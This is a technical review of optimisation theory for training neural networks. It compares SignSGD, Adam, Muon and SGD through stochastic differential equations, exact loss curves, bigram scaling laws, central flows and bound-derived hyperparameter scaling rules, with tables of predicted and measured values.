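A stochastic differential equation replaces an optimiser's separate steps with a continuous path that combines a predictable drift with random noise. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derived such equations for SignSGD, Adam and AdamW. Over a fixed stretch of training, averages computed from the equation differ from the optimiser's by at most a constant times the learning rate η.

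The SignSGD equation has a fast phase, when a slope g is more than about twice the standard deviation σ of its Gaussian noise, and a slow phase, when g is well below σ. In the slow phase the drift is about 0.8g/σ, whereas SGD's drift is g at any noise level. The table shows the equations applied to one weight near its minimum, with curvature 1 and η = 0.001.

| Noise σ | SGD: steps to halve the distance | SGD: final loss | SignSGD: steps to halve the distance | SignSGD: final loss |
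|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 0.00025 | 869 | 0.00031 |
| 10 | 693 | 0.025 | 8,690 | 0.0031 |

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues compare SGD and SignSGD at a fixed learning rate, where ten times as much noise raises SGD's final loss a hundredfold and SignSGD's only tenfold. With Gaussian noise and a single weight, tuning the learning rate removes SignSGD's apparent advantage. If its learning rate rises in proportion to the noise level σ, SignSGD matches SGD's speed at both noise levels, but its final loss is about 1.6 times SGD's. If the noise has infinite variance, SGD diverges and SignSGD is only slightly affected.

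Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues compared simulations of their SignSGD equation with runs of the real optimiser on four small networks, including a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and the loss curves agreed closely. Each simulation needs the network's true gradient and the gradient noise throughout training, so it takes more computation than the run it describes.

The scaling rule that follows from the drift is easier for practitioners to use. Quadrupling the batch size halves σ, which doubles SignSGD's progress per step when noise dominates. But the same number of examples now gives only a quarter of the steps, so the learning rate must double to keep progress per example the same. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tested a scaling rule for AdamW on a language model with 160 million weights, trained on up to 10 billion tokens.

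### Exact curves for linear regression

Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, predicted the whole loss curve of SignSGD on linear regression with Gaussian inputs and one new example per step. As the number of weights grows, the randomness averages out and the loss follows a fixed curve. Simulated runs with 500 weights already matched this curve well.

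Their equations separate several effects that act together in a real run. One is preconditioning, because SignSGD in effect divides each gradient entry by the standard deviation of the matching input. Suppose the inputs are independent, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.0001. SGD's convergence time is then proportional to the average variance divided by the smallest, which is about 5,000. SignSGD's is proportional to the same ratio of standard deviations, which is about 50. Randomly rotating the inputs makes their variances nearly equal and removes the gain, much as rotating the bowl did in the experiments of Balles and colleagues.

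Noise compression is the effect of the sign on errors in the labels. Let ε be the error in a label and R half the mean squared error of the predictions before label noise. The effect depends on

ψ = E[exp(−ε²/(4R))] × √(1 + E[ε²]/(2R))

If all inputs are independent with equal variance and both methods use the best learning rate at each moment, SignSGD's speed is 4ψ²/π² times SGD's. SignSGD is therefore faster only if ψ exceeds π/2. For Gaussian label noise, ψ is 1, so SignSGD runs at 41% of SGD's speed.

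Heavy-tailed noise can make ψ arbitrarily large. For log-concave noise, such as Gaussian, uniform or exponential noise, SignSGD is at most about 2.5 times as fast as SGD. If every label is wrong by exactly +1 or −1, SignSGD nearly stops. At R = 0.05, where predictions are typically off by about 0.3, ψ is 0.022 and SignSGD is about 5,000 times slower than SGD, because the sign of each error is almost always the sign of the noise. The separation theorem for SignSGD does not distinguish these cases because it describes the noise in each entry only by its standard deviation.

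The predicted curves also followed SignSGD's progress on CIFAR-10 images and IMDB film reviews, whose inputs are not Gaussian. But the models in these tests were linear regressions, and the prediction requires estimates of the best weights and the label noise.

*Phases of Muon* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to Muon. With large batches and N × N matrices, Muon's best learning rate should be about √N times SignSGD's, or 28 times for N = 768. The rates chosen for the separation papers' language models differ by a factor of ten, but SignSGD's was the lowest one tried, so the gap between the best rates may be larger.

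### Word frequencies and vocabulary size

The class-imbalance explanation for Adam's lead over SGD came with a toy loss on which gradient descent learns rare words slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how this difficulty grows with vocabulary size. A linear bigram model predicts the next word from the current one alone, with one weight for each pair of words. With a squared loss, the curvature along each weight equals the frequency of the current word, and the distance the weight has to travel depends on how often the next word follows the current one. Kunstner and Bach assume that both frequencies follow Zipf's law, falling as 1/k with a word's rank k.

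With d words in the vocabulary, gradient descent then needs on the order of d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the gap between the loss and its minimum to a fraction ε of its starting value. Sign descent with a well-chosen learning rate needs on the order of √d. To close 90% of the gap with a vocabulary ten times larger, gradient descent needs about eight times as many steps and sign descent about three times as many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the constants set to one, every tenfold increase in gradient descent's steps removes another 21% of the original gap. Kunstner and Bach estimate that sign descent is about a hundred times faster at the vocabulary sizes of real language models.

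The result depends on the 1/k law. If the frequencies fell as 1/k², gradient descent would need fewer steps than sign descent, because its step count would not depend on the vocabulary size while sign descent's would still grow with it. Under the 1/k law, worst-case theory would have given the wrong ranking, because the known bounds on step count for sign methods grow with the number of weights, which is d², while those for gradient descent grow with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is only d.

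On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss curves of both methods came close to the predictions. After Kunstner and Bach fitted one constant for each method, the number of steps also grew with the vocabulary as predicted. This tests the frequency assumptions but not the link to deep networks, because the trained model was again the bigram model.

The theory cannot explain the gap between SGDM and Adam that Zhang and colleagues found on the human genome, because √d and d^(1−ε) are both small for a vocabulary of five symbols. The gap remained when they grouped the symbols into longer tokens, which made the vocabulary larger and the token frequencies uneven.

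### Averaging out the oscillations

When every step uses the full dataset, there is no noise, and the differential equation for SGD reduces to the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. Real gradient descent leaves that path at the edge of stability, where it oscillates along the directions of highest curvature. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) predict the average path through these oscillations rather than each individual swing.

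The loss ½yx² shows why the swings matter. Its curvature along x is y. If x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the slope along x averages to zero, but the slope along y is x²/2 = 0.005 every time, so each step lowers y. An oscillation along a steep direction therefore reduces the steepness. The averaged path, called a central flow, adds this effect to the ordinary gradient, with swings just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising above 2/η.

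The central flow predicts a smoothed loss curve from the network's own loss and the learning rate, with no simplified data or fitted constants. Its predictions matched long runs of gradient descent and of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, with high accuracy on a variety of practical architectures. The theory also explains why the loss can rise for a few steps and still fall over a long stretch. The measured loss is the loss on the central flow plus a contribution from the weights oscillating around it. For RMSProp, these oscillations also steer the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where the optimiser can take longer steps.

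Central flows match real networks more closely than any other theory here, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive them informally and only for full-batch training. Computing a central flow also takes more computation than training the network, because the flow must keep track of the directions of highest curvature. It therefore helps to explain a training run but can't replace it.

### Worst-case bounds as forecasts

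A bound on the gradient norm usually contains the learning rate, the momentum and the batch size, so one can ask which values make it smallest. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, did this with Kovalev's bound for normalised SGD, SignSGD and Muon. For fixed momentum and a large budget of T tokens, the bound is roughly

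C₁B/(ηT) + C₂/√B + C₃η

where the C's stand for constants. For a given batch size B, the best η is proportional to √(B/T). Choosing B as well gives B ∝ T^(1/2) and η ∝ T^(−1/4), so a budget 16 times larger calls for batches four times larger and half the learning rate. If the batch size has to stay fixed, the best settings follow the same powers of T as in the SignSGD theorem of Jiang and colleagues, −1/2 for the weight of each new gradient and −3/4 for the learning rate.

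Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*, analysed a family of methods that includes Scion, a relative of Muon. They also assumed that the gradient norm is at least a constant times the gap between the loss and its minimum, which rules out plateaus where the loss is high. In a 124-million-weight language model, the relationship between gradient norm and loss was close to linear once the loss was below 5. Their bound gives a batch size proportional to T^(2/3), a step size proportional to T^(−1/3) and constant momentum.

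Shulgin and colleagues collected measured exponents from four studies. DeepSeek and StepLaw used AdamW, von Rütte and colleagues (2025) used LaProp (an Adam variant), and *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) used Scion. The table gives the exponent of T.

| Source | Best batch size | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of Shulgin and colleagues, fixed momentum | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Bound of Islamov and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.33 |
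| DeepSeek, AdamW | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| StepLaw, AdamW | 0.57 | +0.31 |
| von Rütte and colleagues, LaProp | 0.82 | +0.28 |
| *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Scion | 0.45 ± 0.07 | −0.28 ± 0.07 |

All the measured batch sizes grow with the budget, as both bounds imply, but two of the four learning rates rise when the bounds imply they should fall. The two studies that found rising learning rates separated the effect of the budget from that of model size. DeepSeek did not, so its falling learning rate may only reflect larger models. Shulgin and colleagues suggest that a rising learning rate can appear if the extra budget goes mostly into larger batches rather than more steps. The bounds agree best with the measurements for Scion, which they cover directly; for Adam, they rely on SignSGD as a stand-in. The Scion figures fit a batch exponent of 0.50 better than one of 0.67.

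Shulgin and colleagues also trained a 160-million-weight language model with Adam at constant learning rates. With batches of 32, the best rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens, in the predicted direction. At 5 billion tokens, the best rates were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 for batches of 32, 128 and 512. This is a tenfold rise, where a square-root rule predicts a fourfold one, though the rates they tried were about a factor of three apart. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate for larger models also fell, but only slightly, as the training run lengthened to 100 billion tokens.

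Islamov and colleagues ran the stricter test by computing the new settings before running the larger jobs. They tuned the 124-million-weight model on 1.3 billion tokens, which gave a batch size of 256 and a step size of 0.00036.

| Model | Tokens | Predicted batch size | Predicted step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 2.7 billion | 416 | 0.00030 |
| 124 million weights | 5.3 billion | 672 | 0.00024 |
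| 124 million weights | 8.0 billion | 896 | 0.00021 |
| 1 billion weights | 10.8 billion | 1,120 | 0.000195 |

In all four cases the predicted step size was close to the best one found, and the best momentum barely changed. For the larger model, batches of 1,024 did better than batches of 2,048 or 4,096. Because the predictions start from a tuned run, the bound only has to give the right ratio between two runs, so its loose constants largely cancel. The predictions also use measured estimates of how curvature and noise conversion change with model size.

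Kovalev's inequality holds for every problem in its class, whether the data is genomes or text, but using it to choose settings gives up that guarantee. The settings that minimise an upper bound need not minimise the loss, and no theorem limits the difference. The bigram model gives the actual number of steps, up to a constant, but only for its own problem. It is of little use on a five-symbol vocabulary, where a worst-case bound would still be true but probably far too loose to help.

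Dang and colleagues compared the two approaches. They derived one rule for Muon from a stochastic differential equation, which scales the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and another from a bound, which scales it with the square root of the batch size. They tested both among hundreds of candidate rules. On an image classifier, the rule from the bound was the best of all, and its loss stayed within 0.006 of the loss after full retuning. On a language model, both rules did worse than leaving every setting unchanged at batch sizes of a million tokens or more. The best rule there raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size up to 512,000 tokens, and beyond that kept them fixed and raised the weight decay instead.
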